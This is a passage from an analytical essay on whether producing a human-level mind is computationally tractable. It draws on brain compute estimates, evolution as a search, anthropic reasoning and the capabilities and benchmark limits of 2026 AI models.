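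Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify a size, but people could test their claim that existing AI systems don't meet even its very low standard. In the earlier example with 1,024 possible behaviours, random choice matches what people might do 1.56% of the time. If a program managed 1.57%, showing that it was better than chance would take roughly 14 million test situations. But if it matched people in five situations out of ten, those ten would be enough, because random choice does that well only about once in 4.5 million attempts. The hard part would be agreeing beforehand on which behaviours count as human in each situation.

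## The human brain and evolution as existence proofs

The human brain is the best-tested system that handles new problems across unrelated domains, and it runs on about 20 watts. It is a counterexample to any argument that no physical system can run a general-purpose mind in a practical amount of time, unless such a mind must reason perfectly, which people don't.

### What a brain can compute on 20 watts

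The brain's power supply also rules out exhaustive search as the way it works. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Twenty watts therefore allows at most 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second, or 1.7 × 10³¹ in an 80-year lifetime. A brain that did nothing but work through a truth table, erasing one bit per line, could finish the table for 103 propositions in that time but not for 104. People have far more beliefs than that, so they can't be checking every combination of truth values.

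In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) used this energy limit as one of four ways to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do whatever a brain can. He counted floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Another method counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between one and a hundred operations to imitate the effect of each signal, it needs about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith also scaled up from artificial systems that do some of the work of the retina or the visual cortex, and looked briefly at how much information moves around the brain. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more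 than 10²¹ are needed. He added that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that the energy limit isn't conclusive.

Later estimates still vary widely. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) estimates between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 6.2 × 10¹⁸. Even the lower end of that range assumes that all 86 billion neurons fire a thousand times a second. Real neurons fire far less often, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to a measure of what the brain does.

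Copying a brain might take much more computation than matching its abilities. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), the hardware needed for a copy is "radically uncertain", with estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, because nobody knows how much biological detail matters. The top of that range is more than a hundred million times the rate Landauer's principle allows a brain, so most of those operations must go to simulating chemistry.

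By Carlsmith's preferred estimate, the hardware to run a mind already existed in 2020, when the supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough for 400 brains. He stresses that such hardware is no use without the right software, which may be very hard to create. He gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

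### From a brain to a machine

Someone can accept that brains think and still doubt that machines ever will, because a brain isn't a computer. The usual reply is that the brain obeys physical laws, and a computer can work out what those laws imply. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. This is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. It guarantees only that a simulation is possible, and one that took a billion years per thought would not answer an argument about intractability. The estimates above suggest that a machine could simulate a brain at its normal speed, provided the simulation can leave out most of the brain's chemistry.

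Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the reply from physics, although they don't think anything non-physical happens in the brain. They say their argument is about "the availability of models", not speed or hardware. They argue that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of anything as complex as a human being. They regard Deutsch's principle as an unproven conjecture. Even if it is true, they say, it only describes what a computer could do once somebody had supplied the equations and the starting state. For a brain, the starting state would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Neither a faster computer nor a proof that P = NP would help, in their view.

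Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical reason is that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, which roughly means that an average over many cases can differ from what happens in a single case over time. They take an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, reaching about 130 times the stake after 100 rounds. But a win and a loss together leave a player with 90% of what they had, so the typical player ends up with about half a per cent of the stake. They argue that machine learning has a related problem, because a method that does well on past data may do badly once the process behind the data changes, and they think human life is always changing in this way.

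The brain poses a problem for this argument. Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with such an environment. If the brain uses a model to do this, then an adequate model exists and is small enough to fit in a brain. If it doesn't, then coping doesn't require a model, and perhaps a machine could cope without one too.

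An algorithm can respond well to a system without reproducing everything the system does, which is a reply to the possible objection that machines are different because they run algorithms. A thermostat, for example, keeps a house warm without a model of the weather. People can also produce an ability they can't model. Shepherds bred dogs that could manage a flock centuries before anyone knew about genes or neurons.

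Landgrebe and Smith also object that an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only "one trajectory of a non-ergodic system" and would be no better at forecasting an open environment. But every person is also just one trajectory and can't forecast an open environment either, so a simulation with these limits would still be as intelligent as the person it copied.

Their point about measurement is stronger. Nobody can record the state of 10²⁶ particles, so nobody could copy a person's brain particle by particle. But a general-purpose mind doesn't need a particular starting state, since billions of people with different brains have such minds. Landgrebe and Smith note that drugs impair the mind even when they disturb only part of the brain's functioning. Yet people remain intelligent after drinking coffee or losing some neurons, so much of the brain's detail probably doesn't matter.

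They leave open the possibility that the brain's workings are computable and that a program for a mind exists and runs quickly. They deny only that anyone will ever obtain such a program. Their argument is therefore about the search for a mind, and natural selection produced one without modelling anything.

### Evolution as a search

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, human engineers can probably produce human-level AI before long. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes this argument along with an older one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it.

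Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways to argue that engineers can create intelligence because evolution did. One is that the search can't be extremely difficult if a blind process succeeded at it, so clever people should succeed too. This argument requires independent evidence that people are good at such searches. The other is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer, in which case it matters how much computing evolution did.

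As part of a forecast of transformative AI (AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did), Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total number of operations performed by our ancestors' nervous systems. She assumed that for most of the time since the first neurons appeared, our ancestors were like nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems perform perhaps 10,000 operations a second. With about 10²¹ of them alive at any time, they would together perform 10²⁵ operations a second, or about 10⁴¹ over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

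By comparison, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 32 years. On these figures, evolution used 10¹⁷ times as much computation to produce the human mind as one brain uses in those 32 years. Fugaku could run 400 such brains at once, but it would need about 8 × 10¹⁵ years to repeat evolution's computation, more than half a million times the age of the universe.

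Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They calculated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second to simulate 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons were. The lower figure appears to be a mistake. Even at one operation per neuron per second, the least demanding option they consider, their own numbers give 10³⁴ operations a second, or about 3 × 10⁴¹ over the year, which is close to Cotra's total.

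The total may leave out a large amount of computation. Organisms evolved in the real world, but engineers would have to simulate an environment. Nuño Sempere argued in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that the total could therefore be too low by many orders of magnitude. In a discussion of the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader suggested that AI systems could instead play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. Shulman and Bostrom had also expected an environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a close imitation of nature, though nobody has shown that such an environment would be enough.

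There are also reasons to think that engineers would need less computation than evolution did. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but no one knows how much. Cotra adds that ecology, not efficiency, determined the size of animal populations. She also notes that training AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than evolution performed in one second. She estimated about a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more computation than all of evolution, even with the methods of 2020.

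In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure using the energy the Earth receives from the Sun. Converting energy into computation at the rate of a human body gave an upper bound of 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations, and the rate of a human brain gave 6 × 10⁴⁰. These bounds depend heavily on how much of the energy went into computing. All the sunlight that reached the Earth in 600 million years, converted at the brain's rate, would come to about 10⁴⁷ operations.

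### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

However much computation evolution used to produce human intelligence, it all took place on one planet. That amount may not usually be enough, because Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. If intelligence is easy to evolve, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level minds, and most planets with life end up with them. If it is hard, only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both cases, every civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence have no one there to notice.

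Philosophers disagree about what to infer from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading rules with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room, and one learns that their room is among the first ten.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, that person should reason as if they were a random sample from all the people who exist. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms, while tails would put only 1% of people there, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour possibilities in which more observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, which cancels the evidence from the room number, so heads and tails are equally likely.

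Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve. If intelligence is easy to evolve, about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets produce people like us, so the rule multiplies the odds that it is easy by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if other evidence favoured the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of this rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. Such confidence is a reason to distrust the rule. Another is that anyone who follows it and sees the slightest chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does.

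The Self-Sampling Assumption does not favor the hypothesis that intelligence evolves often. If we treat ourselves as a random sample from human-level observers, we will find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that outcome is common or rare. Evidence of how common it is therefore has to come from events that weren't necessary for observers to exist.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, is evidence that some abilities involved in intelligence can evolve without astronomical luck. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, use tools too. One called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a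 bucket of food out of a tube. If these abilities were so improbable, we would expect to find them only in our own lineage.

Shulman and Bostrom point out several gaps in this evidence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, so the origin of neurons could still have been a fluke. That ancestor, a worm, may also have had some obscure feature that made intelligence possible later, just as the animals that evolved eyes separately all inherited the same light-sensitive proteins. Further evolution might never be able to turn an octopus's way of thinking into human-level thought. No other species has reached the human level, perhaps because it is hard to reach or because the first species to reach it takes over the planet.

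### How many lucky steps there were

The timing of evolution limits how many strokes of luck there could have been. Call a step hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps, one after another, within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. If life on Earth has had 4.4 billion years and has 1.1 billion left before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, then only a fraction (4.4/5.5)ⁿ of the planets that produce intelligence should do so as early as Earth did:

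| Hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

So there were probably no more than a handful of hard steps. If there were seven, the chance that two of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees would be under 1%.

The physicist Brandon Carter, who began this line of reasoning, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same timing. Before looking at the evidence, we have no reason to expect the typical time needed to evolve intelligence to be close to the lifetime of a planet, rather than far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, people should have appeared much earlier than they did, so it is probably far longer.

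The model also limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's example of someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successes, a lock that takes ten hours on average to open will seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour, and so will one that takes a million years.

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil considered what this means for Cotra's figure. Using Hanson's model of how alien civilisations spread, he put the chance that a given planet produces intelligent life at about one in 10²⁰. The chance of success grows as tⁿ, where t is the length of the search and n is the number of hard steps. With ten hard steps, a search that lasts 100 times as long is 10²⁰ times as likely to succeed, so 100 times as much computation as Earth used could be enough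 for engineers. With only one hard step, they would need 10²⁰ times as much. The estimate is speculative, but it shows that engineers would need far less extra computation if intelligence depended on several moderately unlikely steps than if it depended on a single extremely unlikely one.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma and the lock that clicks

Guerzhoy uses evolution to pose a dilemma for anyone who thinks producing minds is intractable. A physical process on Earth produced organisms with human-level language. If P ≠ NP would make producing such organisms intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, which we may observe only because of a selection effect. Guerzhoy thinks the first option is clearly better, because doubting P ≠ NP is merely unpopular. Sceptics who take P ≠ NP for granted may therefore be begging the question.

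*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on LessWrong, conjectures that designing a general-purpose mind takes exponential time, and that evolution achieved this unlikely result only because an infinite universe gave it endless attempts. The post suggests that a "hard" module appeared by chance in a chimp-like ancestor, and that natural selection then quickly adapted the rest of the mind to it. A single hard step like this is consistent with the timing evidence.

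There is also a possibility besides Guerzhoy's two. A burglar who opens a lock with 100 on-off switches may have a fast method for all such locks, or may have made an extremely lucky guess. But perhaps this lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, so anyone can open it in 100 flips or fewer. Other locks may be silent, so opening locks in general may be just as hard as before.

Evolution also solved just one instance of its problem. Even if finding minds is intractable in general, evolution could have found one without P = NP or astronomical luck, as long as small improvements to a nervous system usually helped the animals that had them. The instance may also have been small enough to solve despite the general intractability. When a reader raised this possibility in the LessWrong discussion, the post's author agreed that human-level intelligence might be feasible even if the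 general problem takes exponential time.

Evolution can't have tried every possible genome. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. Even 10⁴⁰ trials would cover every combination of only about 130 yes-or-no choices, while the human genome contains about six billion bits. Unless evolution succeeded almost entirely by luck, some kind of feedback on partial progress must have guided the search. Even if P = NP, that alone wouldn't explain evolution's success, because mutation and selection might still not be a fast method.

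Guerzhoy could reply that an easy instance is itself an unlikely event, so Earth would still have been lucky, but in the problem evolution faced instead of in the solution it guessed. That would be right if easy instances were exponentially rare, but they can be common, as they are among random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable. A lucky guess by evolution would not make the search easier for engineers, whereas a problem that gives feedback on partial solutions could also guide them. Engineers who want a mind that can cope with this world face much the same problem as evolution did, though their methods might not detect the same feedback.

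Octopuses and crows evolved their intelligence separately from ours, which is evidence that natural selection can reward the intermediate steps for part of the way to human intelligence. There is no such evidence for the steps from their abilities to ours, which only one lineage has taken. Anyone who argues that evolution faced an easy instance of the problem also has to explain why it was easy. Rich and colleagues ask the same of psychologists who leave the hard computation to evolution.

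The dilemma is more effective against the stronger claim that finding a human-level mind takes more computation than a planet can supply. That claim is about the instance that evolution faced on Earth, so its defenders can't say that the instance was easy. They have to accept that an astronomically unlikely event occurred.

Evolution's success is not a counterexample to van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, because evolution had no samples of human behaviour to learn from. Children come closer to being a counterexample, because they learn human behaviour partly by watching people. But a child starts with a brain that evolution took some 600 million years to shape. Children therefore show that a learner with the right inductive bias can learn human behaviour with about 10²⁴ operations, but they don't show how hard it would be for engineers to find that bias.

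## Present AI systems as existence proofs

Engineers have found learning methods whose inductive biases suit much of what people do. They went from the first trainable neural networks, in the 1950s, to the language models of late 2026 in less than a human lifetime. These models provide more direct evidence than brains or evolution of how much computation it takes to find a mind, because their developers have disclosed roughly how much went into some of them.

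### What training cost

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Anthropic then clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

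Carlsmith estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years, so training one of these models takes at most as much computation as 100 brains perform in that time. Cotra's estimate for the whole of evolution is a million billion times larger than this training computation. The supercomputer Fugaku could complete the training in about eight years. The same number of operations, at one per line, would complete a truth table for 86 propositions but not for 87, so training can't work by trying every possibility.

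Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the post, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. The figure also excludes OpenAI's models and the research that came before each training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, explains that a great deal of computation still goes into experiments and generating training data. Even if all this multiplied the computation by a thousand, the total would be 10²⁹ operations, a trillionth of Cotra's figure. Engineers found a way to produce whatever these models can do without repeating anything like evolution's search, although they had human writing to start from.

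### What the models can do

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI's report on the result, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In October 2026, OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

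AI systems' ability at software work is usually measured by how long the tasks they can finish would take a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

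Van Rooij and colleagues predicted that performance could not scale up like this without astronomical resources. Suppose each extra hour of task length doubled the compute needed for training. A model that could manage 40-hour tasks would then need about 550 billion times as much compute as one that could manage one-hour tasks. If the 40-hour model took 10²⁶ operations to train, the one-hour model would have taken about 2 × 10¹⁴, which Fugaku performs in less than a millisecond. No one has trained a useful programming model with so little compute, so the requirement can't be rising that steeply. A slower exponential would fit the record, however. If the compute doubled with every ten extra hours, the 40-hour model would need only about 15 times as much as the one-hour model.

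The models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

AI agents also do worse at real work than tests suggest. OpenAI estimates that they complete 46% of its own research assignments that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March 2026. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that success varies widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.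 Ramez Naam, whose argument about diminishing returns Gwern disputed, uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that test results badly overstate what AI can do, because test designers prefer tidy tasks that a program can mark.

Naam's criticism matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will replace researchers, but less for an argument about impossibility. Although an agent that completes a third of its day-long assignments is a poor substitute for an employee, it still refutes the claim that no machine could complete any such assignment.

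### One learning method for many subjects

One of Cosmides and Tooby's objections to a general learner was that it would have no single signal of success. Language models avoid this problem in the first stage of training, when the network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage. Its error is measured against what actually follows, and it is corrected in the same way whether the passage is about chemistry or an insult at a wedding.

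Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, thinks that finding signals like this was as important to recent progress as bigger computers. An image generator learns by estimating the noise that has been added to pictures. A chess program gets only a win or a loss at the end of a long game, so its designers train it to predict how promising each position is and use later positions to correct those predictions. In every case, training then makes small changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that reduces the error. This is called gradient descent.

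A network with a trillion parameters has far too many possible settings to try them all, but gradient descent uses each example to work out which way to adjust every parameter. Nothing guaranteed that language, pictures and board games would all give such useful feedback. Rothschild calls the fact that they do a substantive discovery about those problems, and notes that not every problem does. For example, general-purpose networks that observe moving objects do not recover Newton's laws without specially designed help.

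Rothschild also quotes Carruthers, who wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why networks of this kind could not explain structured thinking. Those reasons now look much weaker, as does the general claim that a learner needs a separate mechanism for each subject before it can achieve anything.

But language models don't fully refute the claim about our ancestors. They are trained on far more text than any person could read, and Pleistocene children had no text at all. A language model can learn Hamilton's rule because biologists wrote it down, but people who lived before those biologists couldn't learn it that way. A learning method that needs trillions of words may be feasible for a company with a data centre but not for a child.

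A general learning method isn't a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus has written cognition as a function, f(a, r, k, e), of algorithms, formats for representing information, innate knowledge and experience. On his account, empiricists set innate knowledge and formats to zero and keep the algorithms to a minimum. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, objects that hardly any empiricist has believed this. Locke and Hume both assumed inborn faculties such as memory and imagination, and denied only that people are born with ideas.

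Buckner therefore proposes asking how wide a range of inputs each inborn part responds to. A frog's mechanism for catching flies responds to very few, while a memory can store anything. Modern networks start with general parts like this, and Buckner takes their success as evidence that a mind can reach abstract thought without inborn concepts. Rothschild is more cautious about people, since evidence from infants suggests that human learning has special biases for number, space and other minds, and a general mechanism could work alongside those. AI's success shows that such biases aren't needed for everything, but not that people lack them.

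### Picking out what matters

Fodor's version of the frame problem is about picking out what is relevant. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turns this into a test. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, including that mimosas are in bloom, that an apartment building could collapse at any moment, and that trains are running late. It has to direct a visitor to the library and explain which facts matter. Then the path near the café closes and the visitor decides to take a train to a museum after the library, which makes the train delays relevant.

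Oka tested 12 models, one of them in two versions, giving each the problem five times in fresh conversations without worked examples. Answers could earn up to ten points on each of six criteria, including selecting relevant information and adapting to the update. Four of the models were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several of these four scored consistently high. The rest were small open models with roughly one to four billion parameters, and their results varied.

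This is weak evidence that models have overcome Fodor's problem. There are only ten facts, so the model can consider each in turn, whereas Fodor's problem arises when a thinker has no short list to start from. The question even includes a hint that some of the facts can be ignored. There is no map, so no one can check whether the proposed route is the best. Oka also limited the open models to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but set no limit for the commercial ones, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

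Long software tasks are a better test, although nobody designed them for this purpose. A programmer who changes one part of a large system has to work out which of thousands of other parts are affected, and running the program often exposes mistakes. Proving an open conjecture is an even better test, because nobody knows beforehand which results in the mathematical literature will help. Models now succeed at both, so some feasible procedure finds relevant information among very many candidates.

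Part of the procedure is simple. In the basic design of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, each layer compares every new token with all the earlier ones. A text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons per layer, but this number grows with the square of the text's length rather than exponentially. The model's parameters hold what it learned in training, and they can affect every word it writes without the model searching through its knowledge one fact at a time.

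The procedure is far from perfect. Landgrebe and Smith complain that AI-written code often ignores the surrounding system's architecture, which raises maintenance costs and sometimes causes outages. They add in a footnote that models program very effectively if people review the results carefully. People also overlook relevant facts, as the microbiologists did before Fleming.

### How much people supplied

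Language models have had a lot of outside help, some of it from their designers, and anyone who cites them as an existence proof has to take that help into account. Rothschild says that training networks to recognise objects is feasible only with a built-in bias like that of the 2012 image classifier. People also designed the transformer's comparisons between words and reformulated problems in ways that made training possible.

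Human writing supplied much more. Suppose a model trains on ten trillion words, and each took its writer one second of thought. By Carlsmith's estimate, the writers' brains would have performed 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times as many as training the model took. Evolution had already shaped those brains, and earlier generations had worked out ideas the writers used. Language models therefore show that roughly 10²⁶ operations are enough to find a capable mind given a civilisation's written record, not that they are enough from scratch. Engineers have that record, so this is the figure that matters for whether they can build such a system.

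Even the new theorems that AI systems prove depend on earlier human work. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of experts accepted it, but in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. The proof is still an achievement, since human mathematicians rely on earlier work too, but part of the search for it had taken place before training began.

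Some systems have needed less human data. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better than any person at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its makers called the method "tabula rasa", or blank slate, though they gave it the rules of the game and a procedure for looking ahead. Go also has a definite winner, so the system could generate as many corrections as it needed, but nobody has an equally easy way to score a novel or a friendship.

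Tools matter less than they may seem to. Lean can detect an error in step 40 of a proof, but it can't supply the idea that would fix it. A model that runs its own code to find errors is doing what human programmers do. A test of what the network can do alone should exclude these tools, but a test of whether a machine can do the job should include them and count the computing resources they use.

### Decoys

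Van Rooij and colleagues call all these systems "decoys" and cite several studies in support. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked language models questions about short sentences and found their answers less accurate and less consistent than people's. Federico Adolfi, one of the Ingenia Theorem's six authors, tested speech-recognition networks with other colleagues. The networks reacted to several kinds of distortion much as people do but failed on one that people can cope with. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues have argued that vision networks match people on ordinary photographs but not in experiments designed to reveal how people see.

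Van Rooij and colleagues also cite work by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Some of these jumps come from the way researchers measure performance. If a model writes a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right 80% of the time, all ten will be right in about 11% of cases. If its accuracy per digit rises to 95%, the whole answer will be right about 60% of the time. A researcher who counted only perfect answers would report a leap where there had been steady improvement. The model did improve, but this is a good reason to distrust claims that abilities emerge suddenly.

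The other studies do show specific ways in which particular systems differed from people. They all predate the models of 2026, which may not have some of the same faults. Bowers's point about method would still hold, since two systems can give the same answers on easy cases while using quite different methods.

None of this supports van Rooij and colleagues' inference that existing systems fail even the theorem's very low standard, and for writing the inference is false. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 words and, on average, 500 of them would be acceptable at any given point in a text. Random choice would then succeed 1% of the time. About one word in 20 of ordinary English is "the", so a program that wrote only "the" would succeed at least 5% of the time, and any language model does far better than that.

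Van Rooij and colleagues explicitly extend their conclusion to language and say that systems can't capture the distribution of human behaviour "even approximately", which weakens any reply that writing is only one kind of behaviour. The example of "the" shows that human writing is an easy distribution by the theorem's standard, and that meeting this standard is no evidence that a system is much like a person. The example doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns arbitrary distributions.

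### Contaminated tests

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the benchmarks, the standard tests on which models have scored so well, don't measure what people think they do. Their main example is SWE-bench, which consists of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. The best models were scoring nearly 80% on a checked subset when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on that subset. The company had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

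Scores understate the models' ability when a test rejects correct solutions and overstate it when the models have memorised the answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a later version that includes code the public has never seen, leading models scored only about 23% at its release. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the drop.

Researchers have found similar problems in other evaluations. In one study, they hid a wrong option from multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could fill in the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method reliably detects contamination in all its forms. AI systems that mark other systems' answers tend to favour long answers and those with impressive-looking citations. On Chatbot Arena, where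 members of the public choose the better of two anonymous replies, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If 20 equally good versions each had a typical random error of 10 points, the luckiest would look about 19 points better than it was.

Landgrebe and Smith take all this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Faulty tests, they write, show only that an ability hasn't been established, not that it is missing, and models have continued to improve on tests that are harder to contaminate. They also predict that models would fail if evaluators kept changing their tests and used only new material, because models can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

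Taken literally, this was false long before 2026. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, so almost every conversation of reasonable length contains some that no one has written before. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean problems that are new in kind. They cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), in which models that reason step by step did well on small puzzles and failed completely on larger ones.

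One of those puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,023 moves with ten discs and 32,767 with fifteen. A solver that knew the method but slipped on one move in a thousand would finish the ten-disc puzzle without error about 36% of the time. With fifteen discs, its chance would be about 6 in a million billion. A careful person writing out the moves by hand would fail in the same way, so the failure doesn't show that the solver can't handle anything new.

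### Theorems nobody had proved

Proofs of open problems avoid most of these criticisms. The training data can't have contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because none existed. Length and confident prose don't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. Lean could still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, but people can read the statement and compare it with the conjecture. Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof contained a completely new construction, so the model hadn't just combined pieces of existing work.

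OpenAI's models solved 372 open problems, fewer than one in ten of those they attempted. That rate would be important in judging their reliability as a tool for mathematicians, but it matters less for an existence proof because luck can't explain the successes. There are too many of them, and a proof that runs to many pages has too many places to go wrong.

These results also make the 97.6% on FrontierMath easier to believe. Models that can settle questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades could plausibly answer difficult questions whose answers are known, so the leaking of FrontierMath problems into the training data is no longer the only good explanation for the score.

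Landgrebe and Smith's central claim is less affected. They distinguish systems that explicit equations can describe from complex systems, such as people and societies, whose behaviour keeps changing. Mathematics belongs to the first group, since a valid step in a proof stays valid, while a good way to run a company may stop working within a year. They could accept every theorem and still deny that a machine will ever cope with an open-ended environment.

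The evidence from changing environments is mixed. OpenAI's research assignments come from a working company whose code and goals change all the time, and agents complete about twice as many of the two-to-four-hour assignments as they did in March. They also make mistakes that people have to correct, and they showed weak judgement in METR's tests. Their ability to do some work in a changing environment is hard to reconcile with the view that adequate models of such environments are unobtainable, but they haven't yet shown that they could manage there for long without supervision.

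### Capability without likeness

Most people would score close to zero on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is evidence that it is not very human-like. Its uneven abilities are also evidence of this, because a person who could settle famous conjectures in theoretical computer science would usually be able to design a useful test of an AI system.

Figures in the Chinese report suggest that likeness and capability can also come apart during training. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so a lower figure means a closer fit to what people write. The capability score is Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The two companies' losses aren't comparable with each other:

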